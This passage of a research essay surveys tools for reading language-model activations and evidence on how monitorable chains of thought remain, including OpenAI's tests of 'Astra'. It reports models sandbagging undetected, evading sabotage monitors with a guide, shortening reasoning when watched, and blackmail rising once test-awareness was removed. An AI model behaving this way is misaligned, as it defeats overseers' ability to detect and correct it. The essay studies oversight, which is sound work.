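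The test used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and real conversations between users and chatbots. The NLA's own reconstructor stood in for the human overseer and scored each candidate account c of an activation h by

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

The test turned the explanation into a vector and measured how closely the vector's direction matched the activation's. This favours the NLA, since a human overseer never sees the activation and didn't train alongside the verbalizer.

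For each of 40 conversations, the NLA's explanation beat eight explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then rewrote each explanation to make one claim false while keeping at least 96% of the words. In one case it changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original explanation beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The standard error of that figure is 6.7 percentage points, based on 35 conversations, so the result is

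(60.2 − 50) / 6.7 ≈ 1.5

standard errors above chance. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%. It is therefore unclear whether the reconstructor could detect a single false claim at all. The contrast with identification is much more secure, because even the top of the interval is a long way below a perfect score.

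The vector reconstructed from a rival explanation with one false claim was, on average, only 0.06 degrees further from the activation than the vector from the original explanation. A light paraphrase that kept every claim was 1.78 degrees further away, so rewording a true explanation increased the distance about thirty times as much as including a false claim. An explanation of a different conversation was nearly 24 degrees further away, which is why identification was so easy.

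The 60.2% may reflect a weak sensitivity to truth, since the original scored higher only 48–51% of the time when Denamganaï swapped single words without making sure that a claim became false. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output was much better than the cosine score at detecting a milder kind of altered explanation, but Denamganaï hasn't yet tried it on the false rivals. If it works there, the reconstructor's output contains more information about truth than the cosine score captures.

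This single-author draft covers one NLA and tests only claims that can be checked against the conversation, so claims about what a model plans or intends remain untested. The rewriting model made each rival false by adding something that wasn't in the conversation. A monitor that only read the conversation might therefore have done well, but Denamganaï didn't run that comparison.

The experiment also assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true, which Zhang and Turner's results for a similar NLA make doubtful. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one false word with another, and there is no reason to expect a more accurate reconstruction from either. Some of the poor result could then come from the verbalizer instead of the reconstructor, but an overseer would still have little reason to trust the explanations.

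#### Is there a private code?

The reconstructor might misjudge the rival explanations for another reason. If it and the verbalizer had developed a private code during training, it would reconstruct activations poorly from an outside model's text, whether or not the text was true. Denamganaï expected to find such a code and tested for one by having the outside model reword explanations from 60 conversations while keeping their meaning.

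The typical rewording moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. The reconstructor matched explanations to activations with 91.7% accuracy both before and after the rewording. These results agree with the rewriting tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on their own NLAs. The outside model was closely related to the one the NLA was built from, so the two could share tendencies that a human reader lacks.

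Shuffling the words of an explanation did more damage, at 15.2%. Denamganaï thinks this may reflect a convention about word order, but shuffling the words of any English paragraph also destroys some of its meaning. More worryingly, about 5% of the faithful rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance, and nobody could tell from the text which ones would. For the most part, though, the NLA seems to use English in the ordinary way, and its false claims are false when read that way.

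### Activation oracles in practice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the oracles they made from NLAs also invented things with confidence, even though oracles train on questions with known answers. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated story about memorable brand names. They found such inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a plausible answer around the question.

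Other researchers tried the published oracles for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on tasks that matter for safety. On a varied set of reasoning problems, about half of the answers were too vague to be useful. They also asked why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers were both specific and correct, and only about 5% were left after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

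One test used identical words from different situations. The researchers gave the model some problems with all the necessary information and others with a piece missing, then collected 54 phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could have come from either version. The activations differed between versions, but the oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. The model itself may not have detected that anything was missing, in which case the oracle had nothing to find.

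The researchers also asked about subjects that the Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. It had started as a copy of the same model, so it already contained the facts. Li and colleagues warned about this confusion between the two models' knowledge. In a more encouraging test, the researchers pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected the push before it was visible in the text.

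A later team tried to fix these problems and built a set of tests called AObench to measure progress. Some of the earlier failures were partly due to the scoring. An oracle for Qwen tended to answer "no" to everything, so it was right only half the time on a test for sycophancy. But in 83% of pairs, it leaned more strongly towards "yes" for the sycophantic case than for the honest one.

The team also changed the training. It asked the oracle about what the model would write next, chose questions that the text so far didn't answer, and supplied activations from several neighbouring layers. The new oracles were much less vague and made up somewhat less, but the team describes the gain in capability as marginal.

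Sampling improved reliability more. On the word game Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When the team took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were correct. Only about a fifth of cases produced an accepted answer, but an overseer would at least know which answers to take seriously. Agreement is a weaker safeguard when an oracle has a strong default, because an oracle that always answers "no" will give consistent answers even when they are wrong.

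### Replies to the sceptics

Anthropic's researchers accept much of this criticism and treat explanations as hypotheses. In the Russian case, the faulty training data would have been convincing evidence even if the NLA were unreliable in general. When an overseer checks everything that matters by another method, a false explanation wastes her time but doesn't mislead her.

This is a good defence of verbalizers in an investigation, where a few people study a few transcripts. But the defence depends on having another method, which isn't always available for a claim about what a model believed, and it helps only with what the explanation mentions. If a model has a bad motive and the explanation describes a harmless one, nothing prompts the overseer to look further.

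A more ambitious reply is to change what the training rewards. Denamganaï proposes adding a term that makes explanations rule out false accounts. One common form of such a term is

loss = max(0, γ − s(true) + s(best false rival))

where s is the score of an account and γ is the margin by which the true one should win. If γ is 0.10, the true account scores 0.80 and the best false one 0.79, the loss is 0.09, and training would push the two scores apart. The present reconstruction loss ignores the false account altogether.

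But someone has to label the accounts true or false, and for claims about a model's thinking this brings back the problem of latent knowledge. Denamganaï gets around this by having researchers cause the internal state, so that they know what it is. For example, they could add a vector to the model's activations that pushes it towards some trait, without changing the conversation. The same conversation would then occur with two different internal states, and a monitor that read only the text could do no better than chance at telling them apart. Researchers would still have to confirm by other means that the vector had the intended effect, and the altered activations might be unlike any that the model produces by itself.

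Chen's method, Flow-NLA, needs no such labels. An ordinary reconstructor gives a single best guess, so two explanations can earn the same reward even when they imply different sets of possible activations. Flow-NLA models the whole set of activations that an explanation implies, and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that make the real activation likely. On three model families, this kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of confabulation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes changing the target model instead, so that overseers can verify explanations of its activations. As with chains of thought, this could carry the risk that a model trained to have readable activations might learn to make them look acceptable to overseers.

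The newest reply is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* by Bazzani and Mossing (2026). Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper. They let an NLA use activations from several layers and positions and reduced the number of false claims it makes. They also built tests closer to an auditor's work, such as checking whether an NLA reveals that a hint misled the model or that the model made something up without saying so. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of them, so a developer who keeps training to improve reconstruction may get a worse tool for audits.

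## How much reasoning happens without text

Checking a verbalizer's claims is hard, and it is worth doing only if models do something important without writing it down. Otherwise, an overseer can rely on the chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI described the reasoning of then-current models as generally easy to monitor. By December, both OpenAI and the British government's AI testers had reported that this was changing. OpenAI said one reason was that newer models can work out more before they write anything.

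### Three minutes of human work

Ward, Gould and Woodruff made the broadest measurement in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which extends earlier work by their co-author Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions about mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety topics such as scheming. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. Researchers call a model's results under these conditions its no-CoT performance.

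To put such different questions on one scale, the team estimated how long each would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. They had recorded times for some sets, ran small trials for others and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a question that takes a person t minutes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

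H is the time horizon, the length of question the model gets right half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. If H is 3 minutes and β is 0.6 (a value chosen only for illustration), the model would solve 77% of 45-second questions and 23% of 12-minute ones.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). The team also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it, instead of by human times. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

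The slower growth of reasoning without text is somewhat reassuring for people who trust the written chain of thought. When models can write out their reasoning, their time horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 182 days, twice as fast as without text. The trends separate after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text. If the slower trend continues, models reasoning without text will handle tasks that take a human about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030.

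A three-minute question may contain less than three minutes of steps that depend on each other. For example, a person has to check twenty short sums one at a time, while a model can check them in parallel. Some of the questions also test recall more than reasoning. However, Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and may perform below their ability when forced to.

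OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, gives a much higher figure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Astra could do about 30 minutes of human work on mathematics problems without a chain of thought. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings, or about 3.4 years of progress at the rate Ward and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions. AISI also had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. But even a third of its estimate, about 10 minutes, would put Astra ahead of the trend's projection for 2028.

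### Combining facts and using filler

A time horizon doesn't show what kind of reasoning fits into a single forward pass. Researchers use two-hop questions to isolate one small part of that reasoning, the ability to combine two facts. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that an invented woman was born in Lyon, and someone then asks which country she was born in. The model has to get from the woman to Lyon and from Lyon to France. Because nobody has written about her, the model can't have memorised the answer as a single fact.

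*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments of this kind on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but failed when both facts were invented. One possible explanation is that a fact is available only in certain layers. If a model finds "Lyon" in layer 30 but can look up Lyon's country only in layer 20, it finds the city too late to look up the country in that pass. Facts that appeared in thousands of training texts may be available in more layers. These models are old, but the result shows that a model can learn two facts and still be unable to combine them without writing out its reasoning.

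Newer models also benefit more from filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler, but warns against assuming the same of larger models. In a later post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics problems. Adding text such as "Filler: 1 2 3 ..." before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51% (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. This may be because attention only carries information forward, so the model can't use the question when it processes the numbers in the first copy, but can when it processes them again in the second.

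Six percentage points is a small gain, but ordinary text could also serve as filler. Any text gives a model more positions to compute at, so a routine progress report might help in the same way as a row of numbers. A monitor would find nothing wrong with the report's words. Greenblatt's test doesn't show that models use their ordinary writing in this way.

### How looping adds steps

Filler adds room for parallel work, while recurrent depth adds steps in sequence. Take a model with 60 layers whose designers loop the middle 20 of them four times:

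1. The vectors go through layers 1 to 20 as usual.
2. They go through layers 21 to 40.
3. The output of layer 40 goes back into layer 21, and the vectors pass through the same 20 layers again, until they have done so four times in total.
4. They go through layers 41 to 60, and the model writes a token.

The number of layers the vectors pass through is

layers before the loop + rounds × layers in the loop + layers after it = 20 + 4 × 20 + 20 = 120

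The rule of thumb from Sheffield and colleagues gave 82 sequential operations per layer in the earlier example, so the number of sequential operations without intervening text rises from 4,920 to 9,840. With 50 rounds, the vectors would pass through 1,040 layers, or 85,280 sequential operations.

Suppose a calculation needs 300 layers' worth of dependent steps. The ordinary 60-layer model needs at least five passes, so it has to write down at least four intermediate results. With four rounds of looping it needs only three passes and two written results, and with 50 rounds it needs no written results. Looping might also help with two-hop questions, since a fact the model finds in layer 30 is available to layer 21 in the next round.

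Developers like the technique because each round reuses the same weights. Hashim explains that this lets them get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

### The argument over Astra

*The Information* reported on 1 September 2026, based on an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of the model's architecture.

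Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny the report. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, and that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. The four rounds in the example above would just reach that limit if GPT-4 had 60 layers, like the original model in the example. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 didn't give its number of layers, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of steps. Pachocki also said that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI has since attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater capability rather than to looping or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

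Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading chains of thought had been one of the few ways to piece together how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought any move away from readable reasoning would be in the wrong direction.

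The critics' alarm looks excessive if it is about Astra alone. OpenAI could have doubled the depth by using twice as many layers, and probably nobody would have objected. But several of the critics were worried about precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until models reasoned entirely out of sight. That worry is reasonable, since a developer who can train a model with four rounds doesn't need a new kind of architecture to go to fifty, although the training may be harder. Pachocki's reply describes one model and doesn't commit OpenAI, or anyone else, to a limit.

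### What monitors caught and missed

OpenAI's tests of Astra are more informative than the argument about its architecture. The company compared monitors given only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or both. Those given only the chain of thought caught less than they had with earlier models. OpenAI uses monitors given both, which its researchers say still work reliably.

Some of the drop came from Astra writing less. It shortened its chain of thought further when it knew that a monitor was reading and the task was harmful. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought, even at the highest reasoning settings. Astra also had far more control over the reasoning it did write. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time.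 Two earlier models did far worse on this test, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking at only 1.7%.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on a test without the monitor noticing. Astra could do this even when the monitor was built to detect sandbagging, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. In another test, Astra had to carry out sabotage while working on a coding task. A step-by-step guide to the sabotage made it considerably better at evading monitors, though it mostly couldn't evade those that watched its actions closely.

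The most reassuring result came from a mathematics experiment in which OpenAI gave Astra a secret side problem too hard to solve without writing. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor that saw everything detected the extra work every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide reasoning it depends on inside innocent-looking text, and can therefore evade monitoring only on tasks that don't need a chain of thought.

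This is good evidence that necessity still holds for one of the most capable models so far, but OpenAI's inference is slightly too strong. The monitor had instructions to look for an irrelevant mathematics problem, and mathematics is easy to recognise. A harmful task can require a lot of writing, none of which has to look suspicious. For example, an agent preparing to break into a network could list the network's servers and the software each one runs, as any administrator might, without writing down what the list is for.

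Later results have mostly been worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He thinks such monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will, but accepts that monitoring actions as well can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

AISI found that a monitor can miss more violations when it reads the chain of thought. In a simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of them. When it could also read the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, reading the chain had helped in almost every setting. Perhaps GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gave the monitor a plausible excuse for each violation, or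 perhaps two models from one family have the same blind spots. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse, so the result is more a warning than an established effect. OpenAI had also temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process full chains of thought, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective.

In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) summarized AISI's testing since May. It reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

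### Why the chain is becoming less informative

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 10 November 2026) examines two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. A model with high no-CoT capability can leave reasoning out of the text, and one with high CoT controllability can control what the text looks like.

No-CoT capability improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

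log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, measured on the company's own code. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

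Most of that progress is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved steeply since GPT-5.3. This is consistent with most of the gains in the earlier period coming from written reasoning, and it suggests that no-CoT performance could now grow faster than its past trend. But if no-CoT horizons were also growing while perplexity barely changed, as Ward and colleagues found, perplexity can't fully explain no-CoT performance. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

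Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both make models better at controlling their chains of thought. OpenAI's March study had found instead that more reinforcement learning made models worse at this. That earlier result had been one of the better reasons to expect chains of thought to stay informative.

Pachocki and his co-authors concede that both proxies are imperfect. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, models with more control over their chains of thought were not better at evading monitors in separate tests. The researchers still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. This conclusion is more credible because OpenAI relies heavily on this kind of monitoring and has good reason to want it to keep working. Pachocki has also proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly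 on perplexity, and not cross them until they reach a milestone such as "a successor to CoT monitors".

Three weeks later, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offered some grounds for optimism. They add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

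I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a model's response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, H is 1 bit. If reading the chain of thought makes a monitor 90% sure which it will be, H falls to 0.47 bits, so the chain has supplied 0.53 bits of information. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose chains the researchers had deliberately made less informative, for example by compressing them or by training the model against a monitor.

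This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. But it puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which The Decoder reports OpenAI has committed to avoiding for its frontier models. The method also can't make a model depend on its chain of thought. It strengthens the habit of writing informative reasoning, but a model with something to hide might drop that habit when it mattered.

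### From mathematics problems to hidden plans

Most of the evidence on how well models reason without a chain of thought comes from questions with known answers, but overseers worry about plans to do harm. Ward and colleagues think that reasoning that would take a human three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They think it is probably not enough for a complex long-term scheme, such as deciding to behave well in training to gain power later or to collude with other copies of itself.

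Performance on mathematics problems could easily overstate how much a model can plan without writing out its reasoning. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and models have trained on huge numbers of them. A model planning sabotage has to work out who is watching and what they would notice, often in an unfamiliar situation. It also has to be right much more than half the time. If a plan depends on ten independent hidden decisions and the model gets each one right with 50% probability, the whole plan works about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% each, it works about 60% of the time. But on the illustrative curve above, a model with a three-minute horizon is right 95% of the time only on questions that take a person about six seconds.

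However, an agent doesn't have to work out its whole plan at once. It may act for hours, and the files it opens and the results it gets back stay in its context, where they can serve as memory. At each step, the agent only needs to choose the option that slightly favours its goal. Somebody else can also do the planning, as the guide in OpenAI's sabotage test did for Astra and as a web page with planted instructions could do for an agent during a task.

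Models also still write down a lot that they could leave unwritten. Exame reports another OpenAI study from November, in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. Noticing a test takes very little reasoning, so the models write this out of habit rather than necessity. The other attempts are harder to interpret, because a chain that doesn't mention a test could come from a model that suspected nothing or from one that didn't write down its suspicion.

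Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, is probably the clearest case where a small amount of hidden reasoning could do serious damage. The model only has to recognise the test and give a wrong answer, which takes few steps. To a monitor that checks only actions, the wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. To catch it, an overseer would have to find the right answer, or the decision to withhold it, in the model's activations.

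## Whether words can carry what a forward pass computes

A model's decision to withhold an answer is easy to put into a sentence, but the calculation behind the answer may not be. If it isn't, even a verbalizer that never made anything up would give an overseer only part of what a written chain of thought can.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. Two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Later layers combined the results. For example, if the estimate is from 88 to 97, the answer has to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

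When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had read many explanations of addition like this. But to learn to do sums, it only had to get the right answers, so it could develop a different method, and nothing forced its explanation to match. A verbalizer could easily make the same mistake, since it starts as a copy of the model and knows the same texts. An overseer wouldn't catch the mistake by checking the arithmetic, because the steps described do give 95.

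The school method isn't wrong for every model, either. Yan's probes found carries in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although that doesn't prove the model used them. A verbalizer has to describe what a particular model did, and knowing how addition usually works doesn't help much.

Ordinary English can describe the two parallel calculations, but only in summary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) re-examines three components that the earlier study had found in two-digit addition. One becomes active when the sum ends in 95. It combines a signal for numbers that end in 5 with a signal for numbers near 95, then raises the score of 95 and lowers the scores of competing answers. Another becomes active when both numbers are roughly between 25 and 40, or 50 higher, and points to the matching range of sums. A complete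 account in English would list many such components and how much each contributed, and few overseers would call that list an explanation.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's July 2026 paper is mainly about the part of an activation that a model could put into words itself. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text.

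They calculate how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. Then they average the result over positions and a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens leaves out the matrix, so it often produces nonsense in earlier layers. In a single text, a change might make "Paris" more likely for some reason peculiar to that text. Averaging keeps only the effects that hold across many texts.

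Each token has its own direction at each layer. J-space is the researchers' name for all the vectors that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

To test whether the model reasons with these directions, they replaced one with another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" in its J-space, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap made the answer that fits the new word the model's top choice 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

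A harder test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For each unspoken middle step, the researchers built a vector by averaging activations from prompts that implied the step, without using the lens. They split this vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space content for that step fixed. So most of the remainder's effect came from changing which words were active.

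This is good evidence that the model used the named concept to reach its answer. But the researchers chose questions whose middle step has a name, such as "spider" or "China", so the test can't show what happens when the middle step has no name.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position, sparing any word the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. They think the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to keep in its J-space.

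### What stays outside the J-space

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Variance measures how much activations differ, not what the differences do, so this doesn't show that the rest matters more. However, when the researchers built attribution graphs out of word directions, most of the influence on the model's output passed through parts of the activations that had no word attached.

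Much of this seems to be routine processing. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Sonnet 4.5's J-space as it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also counts the characters in a line so that it can break the line at the right place. Numbers did not appear in the J-space while it did this, but they did when the prompt asked for the count.

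An overseer reading the J-space during ordinary line-breaking would therefore find no sign of the character count the model was using. Asking the model for the count afterwards would put it there, but only because the question gives the model a different task. The count can still be stated in a simple sentence, such as "This line has 46 characters", and a verbalizer trained to read it might be able to report it. The J-space covers only what the model is ready to output, and an outside observer could describe more of its activations than that.

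The gap between the two may explain a disagreement over the Russian transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied. Their NLA described the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When an auditing agent read the same early positions with the Jacobian lens, it found no words specific to Russian. Perhaps the activations encoded the user's likely nationality in a form that single words don't capture. The NLA could also have been wrong about those tokens, even though the faulty training data confirmed its general explanation.

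Arithmetic falls partly inside the J-space and partly outside it. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49, and its J-space showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested the same problem on Sonnet 4.5 with swaps:

- Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, which is 63 × 2 + 7.
- Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, which is 63 + 7.
- Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.
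- Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect.

The model therefore had a word for the doubling and for each result, but it seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space, as the study of 36 + 59 would suggest. An overseer who could read the words would learn that the model had reached 21 and doubled it, but not how it had added 4 and 17. For most purposes that would be enough, since a written chain of thought doesn't show how the model gets 21 from 4 + 17 either.

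But in a separate test that swapped number words in simple questions, none of the 48 swaps succeeded at normal strength, compared with 42 of 48 for countries. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a way that doesn't match the directions for single number tokens.

### More bits than a paragraph can hold

A short explanation can't contain everything in an activation. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the open models with a public NLA, has activations of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If each number takes 16 bits, one activation can hold at most

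8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

and an explanation of 200 tokens can hold at most

200 × log₂ 128,256 ≈ 200 × 16.97 ≈ 3,394 bits

The limit for the activation is about 39 times higher than the limit for the explanation. The real difference is probably larger, because the explanation's limit is based on every possible string of 200 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If a token of readable English carries about 3 bits, a 200-token explanation holds only about 600 bits.

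But most of the 131,072 bits may not matter to an overseer. Some record numerical differences too small to affect how the model treats the numbers. Others concern grammar and punctuation. By contrast, recording whether a model recognises a test takes one bit, and identifying 56 among the two-digit numbers takes six or seven. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 word directions are typically active at once in the layers where the J-space matters. A list of 25 words would fill a small part of a 200-token explanation.

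An explanation can also help rebuild things it doesn't mention. NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in activations, far more than the J-space accounts for, although the two percentages are measured differently. The reconstructor is a language model, so given an explanation that the text is a legal contract, it can fill in much of the grammar and style that contracts usually have. It could also fill in the usual way of adding two numbers, even if the target model hadn't used it.

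The calculation shows that a paragraph can't hold a complete transcript of an activation. An overseer needs only a few bits of that information, and the calculation leaves open whether the paragraph contains them and whether they have a natural description in words.

### Steps at other layers and positions

Even a perfect description of one activation could miss most of a calculation. In the Opus 4.5 example, 21 reached the top of the list of words about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the last few layers. The researchers confirmed this order by changing the values. Changing 21 around the 71% mark flipped the answer, but changing it much earlier or later had no effect.

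A verbalizer that reads a layer 71% of the way through the model could therefore report 21 and miss the multiplication that comes next. Reading several layers would help, but the overseer would also need to know which activations to read, because a forward pass produces one at every layer and can use those from earlier positions.

Different thoughts can also appear at different tokens. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. In one case, fruit words filled the top of the list at "ook" in "crookedly", while the answer to the calculation appeared at the next word, "on", so an overseer who read only the list at "ook" would have no reason to suspect arithmetic. When one of the two tasks was visible at a token, the other was visible there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control.

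Words can also be spread across layers. As the model read a long list of unrelated words, about six of them were in the J-space at each comma across all layers combined, but only one or two at any single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the rhyme plan in their couplet might be spread out too.

Collecting more words doesn't show how the model has related them. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". A verbalizer can write a sentence that relates the three, which is its main advantage over a lens, but the relation may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge of spiders. The swaps provide better evidence of a link because they test how changing one step affects the next.

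### Whether hidden plans have to pass through words

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a model would keep its intermediate results in a form close to words. If many later computations might need a result, it is efficient to write it once in a format they can all use. A language model also has to produce words eventually, so a word-based format reduces the translation needed. The model's weights fit this explanation, since the MLPs in the layers where the J-space is active amplify word directions roughly ten times as strongly as random ones.

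They compare this with the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. On this view, a plan that a model puts together for a new situation should pass through the J-space, while a well-practised habit doesn't have to.

Some of the evidence concerns things overseers worry about, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 held this suspicion in a form close to words, and it affected what the model did. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the model, the share of runs in which it wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

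A training experiment gives similar evidence. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for its reflections. The training also changed how the model behaved on tasks without the interruption. Its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and rose back to 0.22 when the researchers removed the word directions related to ethics.

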